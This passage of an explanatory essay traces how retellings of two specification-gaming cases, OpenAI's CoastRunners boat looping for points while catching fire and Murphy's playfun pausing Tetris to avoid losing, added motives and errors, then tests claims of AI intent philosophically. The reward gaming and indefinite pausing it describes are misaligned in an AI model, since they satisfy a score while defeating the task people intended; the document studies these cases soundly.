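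Once the game is paused, trying to drop the piece has no effect, and staying paused scores 6. Resuming scores only 2, from the one future that pauses again in time. At the next step, only the clock has changed. Because the scores depend only on what changes from that point on, the totals are again 6 and 2, and they stay the same as long as the clock can rise. At 60 frames a second, a one-byte clock would return to zero within seconds, and a two-byte clock in about 18 minutes.

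The way playfun discards futures strengthens the effect. It counts losses as well as gains when deciding which to discard, so suppose a game over scores −3. At the moment of the pause, the future with Start leads to a game over after both the drop and the pause, for a total of −6. Each of the other futures scores −3 after the drop and 2 after the pause, for a total of −1. Playfun therefore first discards the future that would have resumed the game, although a new random motif can always bring Start back.

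Each of the three parts is necessary in this example. Without the clock, pausing would leave both orderings unchanged and earn 0, the same as losing, because the optimistic score gives no extra penalty for a game over. If the score and the piece count kept their values after the game ended, dropping the last piece would earn as much as any other landing, and playfun would drop it. Without Start among its motifs, playfun could not try pausing.

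The real program had many more orderings, and Murphy did not publish the scores from the Tetris run. The candidates may have been nearly tied at the end. If so, a trivial difference could have led the program to choose Start.

### Why the game stayed paused

In Bubble Bobble, the program eventually found a future that made it worthwhile to resume. Murphy did not explain why this never happened in Tetris, but the two games differ in what a pause can change. In Bubble Bobble, a few well-timed presses were enough to rescue Bub. In Tetris, the stack stays the same during a pause. So does the next piece, because the game chooses each piece one turn ahead. Waiting can change only later pieces, which doesn't help if the game ends before they appear.

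The position may not have been completely lost. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes the game as ending when the next piece no longer has four empty cells to appear in. *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* gives a narrower condition, in which the game ends only if a piece locks while overlapping filled cells, so a piece that appears on top of others can sometimes move clear. A viewer of the record run on TASVideos also noticed pieces appearing in partly filled spaces, which fits the narrower condition. But resuming would have scored well in playfun only if the game lasted until the end of a simulated future. Even if one piece moved clear, the stack was so high that the following piece would soon have posed the same threat.

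Playfun goes back over its recent play to improve it, which might have repaired the stack, but it typically goes back only several hundred frames. Once a pause has lasted longer than that, those frames contain only the pause, and the program can't undo the careless stacking that came before. Murphy was unhappy with the fixed distance and proposed that the program go back further and further when it has few good options left.

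According to Murphy's instructions, playfun runs forever, saving its progress periodically. Saying that it left Tetris paused therefore means that the game was still paused when Murphy ended the run. He did not record how long it had been paused, and playfun might have pressed Start again in a longer run.

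## Comparing retellings with the original reports

OpenAI's post and Murphy's paper both describe software in human terms, though Murphy's paper does this far more freely. Readers need to know the original wording before they can tell whether a retelling added anything to it.

### Human-sounding words in the originals

OpenAI introduced the boat as an example of how a badly specified reward can encourage an agent to "subvert its environment" by putting reward "above other measures of success". The score was the only measure of success OpenAI described giving the agent, though this wording suggests it had several to choose from. Clark and Amodei also wrote that designers need to specify goals that agents can't misinterpret, which suggests that someone had told the agent to finish the race and it had misunderstood. They warned that an agent with a small penalty for leaving the road "might incorrectly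 conclude" that leaving it was no big deal.

A reteller who writes that the agent misinterpreted its goal, or put points before the race, is therefore following OpenAI.

OpenAI uses purposeful language about the boat only to describe how it gets points. The agent "finds" the lagoon, times its movement to hit the targets and "manages to" get a higher score. The post mentions the fire only once, in the phrase that begins with "despite". Clark and Amodei did not write that the agent burned for a reason, or that it accepted the fire for the sake of the points. So a reader who finds a purposeful word in a retelling has to check both whether the post contains something similar and what the word applies to. For example, the post supports "The boat aimed for the targets" but not "The boat aimed to catch fire".

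Murphy went much further in describing game characters as if they had thoughts and feelings. He wrote that Mario gets nervous in front of medium-sized pits and "contemplates suicide" when he has few options left. He called Pac-Man "alarmingly fearless" and said the hero of The Karate Kid doesn't worry much about taking damage. He described Bub as preferring to hide in a corner at first and becoming careful on his last life. People often talk this way about a character they are playing or watching, and few readers would take it as a claim about the software. The remark about suicide comes from a list of planned improvements, where Murphy wanted the program to backtrack further when it had few good futures.

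Tetris has no on-screen character for these jokes to be about. When Murphy wrote that death was imminent and "so playfun pauses the game", the program was the only thing a reader could imagine fearing death. Readers might well believe that Playfun was trying to survive, even if they would never believe that Mario was suicidal.

Murphy explained pausing in the section on Bubble Bobble, where he also wrote that Bub used the Start button "to his advantage". In the section on Tetris, he described the pause and added only the joke about the winning move, so anyone who reads just that section will miss the explanation.

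Murphy's remarks about what the program knew seem to conflict. In the paper, he took the pausing in Bubble Bobble as a sign that the program "knows all the futures are bad". In the instructions he published that August, he warned that a program that pauses a lot probably has no idea what it's doing. The two remarks are compatible if "knows" means only that the futures had low scores. But a reteller could cite the first remark to make the program look shrewd, or the second to make it look clueless.

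Even an author's own summary can be less precise than the full report. In the abstract for his conference talk, Murphy wrote that the program learns by "watching a human play the game", although learnfun ignores the picture. He put "winning" in quotation marks but presented "watching" as literal.

### What the boat was supposed to do

Cade Metz retold the boat story in the *New York Times* in August 2017, eight months after OpenAI's post. He wrote that the boat went "point-crazy", which is colourful but consistent with OpenAI's report that the boat kept collecting points at the expense of the race. He also wrote that a boat has to cross the finish line to win, a rule that does not appear in the post.

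Meigs gave the opposite rule in *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, an article for *Commentary* magazine, writing that a player does not need to cross the finish line to win. Clark and Amodei did not say how the game picks a winner, so their report can't settle the disagreement. The games portal JoriGames describes the aim as reaching the finish line first, which is closer to Metz's version.

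The rule determines whether the circling boat was losing the race or possibly winning it, but it doesn't explain why the boat circled. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, so a rule about winning could have affected the training only if it changed the number of points. Meigs, however, used his rule as the explanation. He wrote that the game doesn't require players to finish, "so the RL agent didn't bother with that nicety", which suggests that the agent knew the rule and took advantage of it.

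Meigs had explained this correctly earlier in the same article, writing that the agent's only incentive was to collect as many points as possible. He also contradicted himself. He credited the agent with a "strategy of not trying to win the race", but if a player can win without finishing, a boat that collects more points than anyone else may be on course to win.

Meigs's account of the training contains a smaller addition. He wrote that when the agent stumbled on moves that brought points, it would "strive to replicate" them. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure makes such moves more likely, and the agent doesn't have to make an effort. Readers can still learn how the method works from his description, which includes trial, error and points. He also quoted OpenAI's sentence about the fire word for word, including "despite".

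### Where the points came from

In their 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues changed a more technical detail when they wrote that the boat's agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track". A shaping reward is an extra reward for steps towards completing a task. Designers add it when success is too rare for an agent to learn from, as a teacher might give marks for working as well as for the right answer.

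In one retelling, OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race and added rewards along the route to help it get there. According to OpenAI, the points for hitting targets were already part of the game, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward. They did not mention a separate reward for finishing that these points could have supplemented.

The two versions suggest different mistakes. In one, a designer adds a shaping reward to guide the agent but guides it badly. In the other, OpenAI used a score that someone else had designed for human players, and did not notice that a player could score well without finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, so a designer could rewrite the reward in that form. That advice is harder to apply to a score that came with the game, which OpenAI would have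 had to replace or add to.

The DeepMind wording is reasonable as an analysis of the game. Targets along a racecourse guide players towards the finish, whoever put them there, so the score worked rather like a shaping reward. But the wording is inaccurate as a history of what the researchers did. Krakovna had earlier put it more plainly in a blog post quoted in Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, where she wrote that the boat kept hitting "the same reward targets".

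Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind also wrote that the reward "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. OpenAI had reported only that circling scored higher than finishing the race normally, not that it was the best possible way to collect points. Although the DeepMind account changes this claim, it does not attribute any wish or decision to the boat, and it leaves out the fire.

Gracie's 2026 blog post *AI Will Cheat to Win* correctly names the score as the reward, but its demonstration program resembles DeepMind's version more than OpenAI's. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 1 point each time it enters a checkpoint and 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the run, whereas OpenAI reported no reward for finishing CoastRunners. The agent loses 0.01 points for most other moves. It can earn about 11 points by passing through the checkpoint once and going on to the goal, or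 about 98 by stepping on and off the checkpoint for the full 200 steps.

### From targets to powerups

Gracie also changed the comparison with people, writing that the agent "scored higher than any human player". He seems to combine OpenAI's claims that the agent beat the human average and that it scored more than a normal finish could earn. Neither claim covers the best human player, who might have circled too.

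He placed the loop near the start of the course, whereas OpenAI mentioned only an isolated lagoon. Retellings have changed the objects in the loop even more often than their location. OpenAI called them targets. The DeepMind article described green blocks, Clark described a single "high-score barrel" in a 2025 speech, and Gracie's post described collectible items. In a September 2026 report, Rogero wrote of a boat "collecting powerups".

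This is partly because Rogero's footnote cites the DeepMind article and not OpenAI's post. "Powerups" is therefore a rewording of "green blocks", which was a rewording of "targets". Most of the new names cause little confusion, but a power-up in a video game usually gives the player an advantage, such as extra speed or protection. A reader might conclude that the boat grew stronger with every loop and survived the fires that way. OpenAI reported only that the targets brought points.

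Some of these details may be correct even though they are missing from the text of the post, because OpenAI published a screen recording with it. A writer who had watched the recording could report that the blocks were green or that the boat hit walls. Meigs mentioned "bulkheads" and Clark mentioned walls, while the text refers only to collisions with other boats. Both writers probably took this detail from the recording. It is reasonable to give retellers the benefit of the doubt on anything the recording could show, but not on the boat's purposes, which it could not show.

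The AI Incident Database entry on the boat case consists mostly of fixed categories, but it still differs from OpenAI's report in two places. It classifies the intent as "Unintentional", defined as an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, which agrees with OpenAI's report. However, it gives the timing as "Post-deployment", although OpenAI described an experiment on an internal benchmark. It also names the AI as the main cause, whereas Clark and Amodei used the title of their post to blame the reward function.

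### From "despite" to "so it could"

Clark (2025), who had helped write the original report, made the most important change to the story by presenting the fire as deliberate. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley, he described how the boat would drive through the barrel, make a hard turn, bounce into some walls and "set itself on fire so it could run over" the barrel again. He added that the boat "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" as long as it got the high score.

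In the 2016 post, the boat achieved its score "despite repeatedly catching on fire". Clark's later wording differs in three ways:

- The boat no longer catches fire but sets itself on fire, so something that happened to it has become something it did.
- "Despite" has become "so it could". In 2016, the fire was something that might have been expected to keep the score down. In 2025, it was a step towards a higher one.
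- The boat is "willing", which suggests that the fire had a cost and that the boat accepted it.

The first of Clark's sentences can be read more generously. "So it could" follows a list of actions that begins with the hard turn, and the turn did bring the boat back to its targets. In a speech, someone can easily make the purpose of one action sound like the purpose of the whole list. But this reading doesn't explain the next sentence, where Clark returned to the fire and presented it as what the boat was willing to do.

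His version could also be partly right about the game. Some racing games put a wrecked vehicle back on the track. If CoastRunners did this, and the boat reappeared close to the targets, catching fire could have saved time and earned more points. Training would then have reinforced catching fire as part of the route. Neither the speech nor the post mentions this. Even if the fire did help the score, that would not mean the boat was willing to burn.

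Clark's later account still deserves some weight, because he was at OpenAI at the time and may remember things that he and Amodei left out of a short post. But he was speaking almost nine years later, and his speech is less exact than the post, mentioning one barrel where the post describes three targets. He may have simplified this detail deliberately for his audience, but he may then have simplified the role of the fire too.

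The speech also had a different purpose from the post. Clark and Amodei wrote in 2016 for readers who might want to design better reward functions. In 2025, Clark was arguing that people should think of modern AI as a "real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine. He used the boat to support this, and told his audience that there was no difference between it and a language model trained on a confusing reward. Describing the fire as deliberate suits that argument better than describing it as accidental.

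He may not have meant "willing" literally. In a note above the published text, he wrote that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware. The note refers to recent systems, and someone who reads only the boat passage won't see it.

OpenAI's 2016 post is the better evidence about the fire. Two people wrote it while they were working with the agent, and their word "despite" fits badly with the idea that the fire helped. The post neither supports nor disproves the purpose given in Clark's 2025 speech, so a writer can attribute that purpose to the speech but not to the post.

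Clark also recalled that Amodei reacted to the boat by saying "I love this boat", followed by "It explains the safety problem". The 2016 post contains nothing like this. It calls the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, then discusses the wider risk. But the remarks don't conflict with the post, and Clark could have heard them as Amodei's colleague. The only reason to doubt the quotation is that Clark may not have remembered the exact words after so many years.

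The 2026 retellings add less purpose to the boat's behaviour than Clark's does. Gracie wrote that the boat drove in circles, "catching fire, crashing into other boats", which gives the fire no function. By the end of his article he shortened this to an agent that "was catching fire instead of racing", which makes burning sound like its main activity, but he still gave no motive. Rogero left the fire out. He wrote that simple algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident" and that training reinforced them because they scored well. He contrasted these early cases with recent models whose cheating looks deliberate, so the boat is his example of a program that did not plan anything.

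### Why the program paused Tetris, according to others

Kotaku retold the Tetris story in 2018, in an article about programs that find unexpected ways to play games. The article correctly reported that the program stacked the pieces badly and paused just before the end. But it also stated that Murphy "used high scores" to teach programs to play, and that the program paused "to prevent itself from ever losing".

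The claim about high scores has some basis in the paper. Murphy thought the score was probably part of many of the orderings Learnfun produced. In a footnote about Super Mario Bros., he guessed that it might be in all of them, though he had not checked. But he did not tell the program to aim for a high score in any game, and in Tetris the measure Learnfun inferred also seemed to include frame counters, which have nothing to do with the score.

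This change leaves the pause without an explanation. A program seeking a high score gains nothing by pausing, because it earns no points while the game is stopped. Kotaku's account therefore needs a second aim, the wish never to lose. Murphy's explanation doesn't need one, because it holds that a paused game still looks like modest progress. A mistake about what a program measures can lead a writer to add a purpose to make the story consistent.

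The word "ever" also implies that Playfun made a decision about the rest of the game. Murphy reported no such decision, and Playfun looked no more than about 13 seconds ahead.

Kotaku was also more certain than Murphy about why the program stacked pieces carelessly. Murphy had written that it "may be because" each piece earns a few points, and that this "probably looks like progress". Kotaku gave the points as the reason, without qualification. Murphy described one pause in one run, but Kotaku wrote that the program "would even pause", as if this were a habit. Each change is small and makes the sentence smoother, but together they turn a single odd result with a tentative explanation into a regular behaviour with a known cause.

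Neither of Murphy's programs took instructions in words, but a retelling could also invent an instruction, for example by saying that he told the program to survive for as long as possible. That would make the pause a loophole in an order and the story a lesson about choosing one's words carefully. An invented instruction can be more misleading than an invented wish because it sounds like a fact about the experiment, so readers are less likely to question it.

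In other retellings, the program "learns" to pause. This suggests that it lost many games, gradually discovered that pausing helped, and paused more and more often. In the run Murphy reported, there is no sign that Playfun had lost a game outside its simulations before it paused. The confusion is understandable, since Murphy used "learned" for the orderings, and Playfun did adjust the weights of its motifs as it played. One program learned a measure of progress, and another found by search that pausing did well on it.

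### What happened to "the only winning move"

Murphy's joke has circulated apart from the paper. In the paper, it is the last sentence of the section on Tetris, directly after the description of the pause. It begins with "Truly", as if Murphy were drawing a grand moral from a silly event. Earlier in the section, he calls the run a "disaster in tetromino stacking" (a tetromino is a Tetris piece).

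The satirical setting makes it harder to tell what is serious, so Murphy wrote in a disclaimer near the top of the paper that the work was "100% real". The disclaimer applies to the programs and what they did in the games, but not to his jokes about them.

Murphy's comparison with *WarGames* was in the paper when it appeared in April 2013, but some accounts say he made it later. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that the writers had not read the Tetris section. Murphy may have encouraged people to skip it, since he recommended a short video version to those who hate reading and called it the more fun way to take in the results.

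A more serious change attributes Murphy's line to the program. In such a retelling, the program looks at the board, reasons that it can't win and concludes that the only winning move is not to play. The error is easy to miss because the paper contains almost exactly these words, right next to the description of the pause, so a reader has to check who said them as well as whether they appear.

Making the program the speaker also adds part of the plot of *WarGames* to the account of the experiment. The film's computer does announce this conclusion, so a reteller who knows the film can easily suppose that Murphy was reporting something similar.

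Kotaku left out the famous line but kept much the same reasoning, explaining that the program paused to avoid ever losing. A safer retelling would report the pause first, then attribute the line to Murphy as his joke about it.

The table sets the main changes beside the original reports.

| Retelling | Original report | Altered detail | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz | No rule for deciding the winner | A boat must cross the finish line to win | Changed rule |
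| Krakovna and colleagues | The reward was the game's own score | The agent received a shaping reward | Changed reward |
| Meigs | No rule for deciding the winner | Finishing is not needed to win, so the agent didn't bother | Changed rule and added purpose |
| Clark | High score "despite" catching fire | The boat set itself on fire to reach the barrel again | Added purpose |
| Gracie | 20 percent above the human average | Higher than any human player | Exaggerated result |
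| Rogero | Targets that gave points | Powerups | Renamed object |
| Kotaku | Measure inferred from the console's memory | Murphy used high scores to teach the program | Invented instruction |
| Kotaku | The program paused before the end | It paused so that it would never lose | Added purpose |
| Versions with "learned to pause" | Search found the pause during play | Training taught the program to pause | Added learning |
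| Versions that give the program Murphy's line | Murphy joked about the winning move | The program reached this conclusion | Joke taken literally |

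## Checking who made each program and by what method

A retelling can describe the circling boat or the paused game correctly and still name the wrong maker, machine or method. It is easier to check these details than to settle arguments about motive, because the primary reports give most of the names and dates. The table lists the credits that the evidence supports.

| | The boat | The paused Tetris game |
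|---|---|---|
| Authors of the report | Jack Clark and Dario Amodei | Tom Murphy VII |
| Makers of the program | OpenAI researchers, not named individually | Murphy |
| Date of the report | 21 December 2016 | 1 April 2013 |
| Where it appeared | OpenAI's website | SIGBOVIK 2013 |
| Game | CoastRunners | Nintendo's version of Tetris |
| Platform | A web game, played through Universe | Nintendo Entertainment System, in an emulator |
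| Method | Reinforcement learning, probably with a deep network | Orderings inferred from a recording, plus search |

### The boat: platform, setting and network

In their OpenAI post, Clark and Amodei wrote "we" throughout and did not say who trained the agent, so "an OpenAI agent" is a safer credit than "Clark and Amodei's agent". They also did not say when the boat first circled the lagoon. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 22 December 2016 in one field and, in another, to 21 December, the day OpenAI published the post, which it marks as an estimate.

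Sources have more trouble with the platform. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a 2025 teaching sheet that accompanies a book on AI and value alignment, calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game". Most of the sheet is accurate, and it correctly names Universe and describes the experiment as internal. But Clark and Amodei's post, which the sheet lists as further reading, shows a web game and never mentions Atari. Dharna and colleagues also called it an Atari game in 2026, so checking one of these works against the other won't reveal the mistake.

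Atari games were a standard test for reinforcement learning in 2016, and Universe offered them alongside its Flash games. A writer could easily have assumed that CoastRunners was an Atari game, though this is a guess. The error also affects how much to trust the exact 20 percent figure, because Universe did not have to read Atari scores off the screen.

The CoastRunners entry in the AI Incident Database has the mistaken label "Post-deployment", which would mean that OpenAI had put the agent into use outside development. Software presumably assigned the label, since it belongs to a set of categories marked "Machine-Classified". The entry also contains the allegation that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", which reads like a template with the same company filled in as developer, user and victim. Anyone who takes it literally will think that a product went wrong.

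It is harder to check whether the boat's agent used deep learning. In their post, Clark and Amodei did not describe any network in the agent, and they mentioned neural networks only once, in a warning about one of their proposed remedies. They wrote that a network used to infer a reward from many similar games might give high rewards for things that match no sensible goal.

The evidence that the CoastRunners agent used a deep network is circumstantial but fairly strong. Universe gave agents the pixels on the screen, OpenAI's starter agent for it had a network of several layers, and by 2016 deep networks were the usual way to learn a game from its picture. It is therefore fair to call the program "probably a deep reinforcement learning agent", but omitting "probably" would present an inference as something OpenAI reported.

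### SIGBOVIK and "100% real"

Murphy's paper is dated 1 April, which might make a careful reader suspect a hoax, and the conference's name adds to the suspicion. SIGBOVIK stands for Special Interest Group on Harry Q. Bovik, a made-up computer scientist whose middle name varies. It was Quarterback in SIGBOVIK's *You Won't Believe This Call For Papers* (2014) and Qatar on the conference page for SIGBOVIK (2020).

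The SIGBOVIK conference began in 2007 and usually takes place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on or around 1 April. The 2014 meeting was on 1 April, and the proceedings of SIGBOVIK (2009) are dated 5 April. A Microsoft developer blog post, *In search of the Ballmer Peak, and other results from SIGBOVIK 2024* (2024), describes the papers as trying to make up for "lack of merit with excess of entertainment".

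Some of the papers still report real work. In 2020, the organisers invited joke versions of serious ideas, serious versions of joke ideas, and papers that were entirely jokes. Murphy's paper is a serious version of a joke idea. He proposed to automate his Nintendo games "in order to save time", then wrote software that could play some of them. In 2014, the organisers gave another of his papers a joke award for "Most Deserving of Being Real Research".

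Murphy therefore had a practical reason to tell the SIGBOVIK audience that his work was "100% real". Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer Could Soon Beat You At Super Mario Bros* quoted the disclaimer without explaining that the conference features spoof research, so readers couldn't tell why he needed it. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* did explain this, and its writer had found no source calling Murphy's work a prank.

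A hoaxer could have written the same disclaimer, so it proves little by itself. Murphy's release of his source code and videos of the results along with the paper is better evidence. He also reported an embarrassing mistake that he found in his code while writing up the work, which a hoaxer seems to have little reason to invent. The code had been giving too much weight to orderings that started high, including the worst ones, which start high and then fall. Correcting this greatly improved the results, after he had spent a long time tuning a different part of the system.

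Publication at SIGBOVIK adds little to this evidence. In 2020, the organisers were willing to accept a review without a paper, so a place in the proceedings does not show that experts checked the work.

### Murphy's degree and his employer

Smithsonian magazine called Murphy "a PhD student in computer science", but he had finished his doctorate six years earlier. On his home page, Murphy lists himself as a PhD alumnus, 2001–2007. The paper's byline has both "Dr." and "Ph.D." Boing Boing's *Solving classic NES games computationally* (2013) and Vice used the correct title. His doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon was on programming languages, not AI.

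The location of the paper may have caused the mistake. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, linked to a copy in Murphy's personal directory on Carnegie Mellon's computer science website. That link could lead a reteller to assume that Murphy was a current student or to credit the program to the university. Murphy had graduated from Carnegie Mellon and the conference was based there, but he did not present the program as the university's work.

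Murphy did not name an employer in the paper either. The copyright notice names an institution, "the Regents of the Wikiplia Foundation", but this is another joke. The biography for his 2013 conference talk describes him as a "professional software-person and whimsical research-hobbyist", which suggests that he worked in software and did research in his spare time, but it does not name a company.

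YouTube's *How Pac Tom spent 16 years running through every street in Pittsburgh*, a post on a blog owned by Google, describes Murphy as a software engineer at Google. But the post dates from after October 2022 and doesn't mention when he joined, so it can't establish where he worked in 2013. His employer that year remains unconfirmed, and a careful credit should leave it out.

Even if Murphy worked at Google then, that would not make playfun a Google project. He ran it on a single six-core computer, dividing the simulations among 12 helper processes. His caption for a picture of the processor under load, "Keeps the bedroom warm", suggests that the computer was in his home.

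### Method errors in the 2013 news

Crediting the Tetris program to deep learning is wrong, because neither learnfun nor playfun used a neural network. Calling it machine learning is easier to defend, because learnfun derived its orderings from data. Murphy placed his method in that field when he discussed overfitting, which happens when a program works well on the examples it was developed on but fails on new ones.

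A person had to play first in the version Murphy ran, though Vice's headline credited the program with teaching itself to beat Super Mario Bros. Murphy had listed self-teaching among his ideas for future work. In that version, playfun would start with no orderings, press buttons at random, test which bytes it could raise and build orderings from the results.

Vice also attributed the failure at Tetris to a design that maximizes points "without planning for the future". Playfun did look ahead, but not far enough.

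Yirka contrasted Murphy's code with programs that learn from human play, but then described the recording of Murphy's play that the code depended on. He also wrote that people could watch the results on the NES console, but Murphy ran the games in an emulator called FCEUX. An ordinary console lacks the save states that playfun's search needed.

### How the wrong maker could get the credit

Boing Boing, Vice, Smithsonian magazine, Yirka, Kotaku and the data and statistics site FlowingData all credit the Nintendo program to Murphy. None attributes it to deep learning, DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. These six are a small sample, and other texts may well contain one of those errors, but without published examples there is no basis for calling the mistake common.

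The following explanations of how someone might get the credit wrong are inferences, since no writer has described getting it wrong in these ways.

The Tetris story is hard to trace. Murphy's title mentions only Super Mario Bros., and most of the early coverage was about Mario too. Boing Boing, Smithsonian magazine and Yirka did not mention Tetris, while Vice reported that the program played Tetris badly but not that it paused the game. Someone who has heard only that "an AI paused Tetris" might not think to look for a paper about Mario. They might wrongly credit DeepMind, because it published its first results on learning Atari games with a deep network in the same year as Murphy's paper.

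The names also appear together in collections of anecdotes. Kotaku based its article on Krakovna's list and introduced her as a researcher on "Google's DeepMind AI project". The article begins with an OpenAI contest involving Sonic the Hedgehog, moves on to the boat and Murphy's Tetris program, and ends with DeepMind's work on StarCraft II. Kotaku credited the boat and the Tetris program correctly, but a reader who half-remembers the article could easily match a company with the wrong game.

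People could wrongly credit the boat to DeepMind in a similar way. In 2020, DeepMind published the article on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues, which includes a clip of the boat. The clip's source line gives the title of the original post and "Amodei & Clark, 2016", but not OpenAI's name. A reader who does not recognise the authors might assume that DeepMind ran the experiment, especially since DeepMind researchers had built their own boat race on a grid in 2017.

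A writer could confuse Murphy's program with MarI/O and wrongly say that it used a neural network. The YouTube creator SethBling presented MarI/O in 2015, and it learned to complete the first level of Super Mario World. Smithsonian magazine's *How Computers Learned to Play Nintendo* describes it as running on a neural network that mimics evolution, and adds that it was not the first AI to play a Mario game. FlowingData brought up Murphy's program that June because of a "project from earlier this week", almost certainly MarI/O, and correctly said that Murphy's took a different approach.

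Murphy's later career may add to the confusion. A writer who looks him up now will find that he is a Google engineer, and YouTube's post mentions that he made a tongue-in-cheek video about neural networks. The writer could easily assume that both facts were true in 2013, and then change "a Google engineer" to "Google" or "DeepMind".

Retellings could also confuse Murphy's program with later Tetris programs such as StackRabbit, which made news by playing the Nintendo version extremely well. Murphy's program did not complete a single line before it paused, so anyone who describes it as an expert player that suddenly stopped has probably confused it with a later one.

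## Testing whether "chose", "wanted" or "reasoned" is justified

Checking whether a program "chose" to do something is harder than checking who made it against a byline, because the answer depends on how the behaviour came about and what the program would have done in other circumstances.

### Aim, means and side effect

Every action has many outcomes, and only some help explain it. An aim is an outcome the agent acts to bring about for its own sake, and a means is an outcome that helps bring about the aim. Any other outcome of the action is a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car. The money is Bob's aim, the burning garage is his means, and the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

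An outcome is a side effect if removing it, with everything else kept the same, would not change the behaviour. Bob would still have burned his garage if Alice had parked elsewhere, so the loss of her car was a side effect. He would have left the garage alone if his insurer didn't cover fire, so the payout was not a side effect. Another way to test this is to guarantee the outcome. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire.

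Some legal definitions of intent also include side effects that were almost certain to follow. Bob did intend to destroy the car in that sense, because he foresaw that it would be destroyed. OpenAI reported nothing to suggest that the boat's agent foresaw the fires.

For the boat, the test is whether an agent would still learn to circle if it were trained on a version of CoastRunners without fire but otherwise identical. It almost certainly would, because the points came from the targets. So on the available evidence, the fire was a side effect. It would have been a means of scoring if the game put burnt boats back near the targets, but nobody has reported such a rule.

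Of the other mishaps in OpenAI's sentence, only going the wrong way is necessary to the loop, because it is part of circling. The boat could follow the same loop without the crashes, just as it could without the fires.

The imagined agent has to train on the game without fire. An agent that had already trained with flames might steer badly once they were removed, simply because the picture was unfamiliar, so a change in its route would not show that it had been trying to burn.

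The paused Tetris game gives a different result. Murphy's run offers a rough comparison with a situation in which the next piece was not about to end the game. Start was among playfun's motifs throughout, yet he reported no pause while the stack was low. This suggests that the approaching end made a difference, although it is only one run. If so, putting off the end of the game was a means of keeping playfun's measure of progress from falling.

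Kotaku's version, in which the program paused so that it would never lose, fails the test. If the game had been certain to end a minute later whatever playfun did, playfun would still have pressed Start, because its simulations were too short to reach that ending and every score would have been the same.

Murphy published the code for playfun, so someone could run the removal test on it by bringing a game to the same point, clearing the stored board and checking whether Start still scored highest. Running the same test on the boat would require training a new agent, because OpenAI did not publish the original.

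### Dennett's stance and the thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) set a more permissive standard for talking about goals. He described three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to work from what its maker designed it to do, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

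A chess player treats a computer as having beliefs and desires when she expects it to leave her knight alone because it knows it would lose a rook by taking the knight. According to Dennett, if such predictions are reliable across a wide range of behaviour, the computer really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

By this standard, "the boat wants points" does fairly well. It predicts the boat will come back whenever the targets reappear, whereas "the boat wants to win the race" predicts it will leave the lagoon. "The boat wants to burn" predicts it will seek out fire even where there are no targets, and OpenAI reported no such behavior.

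But OpenAI had already seen the behaviour that "wants points" predicts. The essay *Grokking the intentional stance* suggests that an account of a system's goals should also predict its behaviour in situations unlike those already observed. For the boat, that could mean moving the targets or stopping them from reappearing. An agent that wanted points would go elsewhere, while one that had only learned a route might keep circling the same spot.

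Agents trained on another game, CoinRun, show why testing matters. The player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Ward and colleagues describe an agent trained on such levels that looked as if it wanted the coin. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent ignored it and went on to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was.

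If the boat's agent always trained on the same course, it too may have learned something narrower than "get points". So the training reward is weak evidence of what a finished agent wants, even in Dennett's sense.

Murphy also ran playfun on other games, which provide some of the variety needed to test claims about what it wanted. The claim that playfun "wants to survive" predicts the Tetris pause, but not Mario's leap into the first pit of World 1-3 or the lives Bub wasted in Bubble Bobble. All three fit the claim that it "wants certain numbers in memory to go up".

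A common objection to Dennett's standard is that too many things meet it. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if assuming that it will behave rationally helps us predict its behavior. By this standard, a thermostat believes that the room is cold and wants it warmer.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case but ruled out the lectern he was speaking from. Saying that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put. He also conceded that a thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. In his view, the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one.

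The philosopher Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule that excludes thermostats. It allows us to explain a set of behaviours by beliefs and wants only if they have nothing simpler in common. Bennett imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical trigger fully explains the waving, so there is no need to say that the creature wants food. The rule does allow us to say this of an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, if nothing simpler connects those behaviours.

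The boat's reported behaviour is one loop in one lagoon, which doesn't show whether it would pass Bennett's test. The case for Playfun is stronger, because it ran to the right in one game, shot bubbles in another and paused in a third, and each action scored well on the measure it had for that game. Even so, passing the test would justify saying only that Playfun "wanted its numbers to rise", not that it wanted to win at Tetris.

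### Intention as a calculation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also gave a mathematical version of the removal test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward and colleagues revised it for AI agents. Both versions start from an agent's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and compare what the agent did with something else it could have done.

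Suppose the agent follows a policy π and could have followed π′ instead. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes of π. Leaving chance aside, the agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

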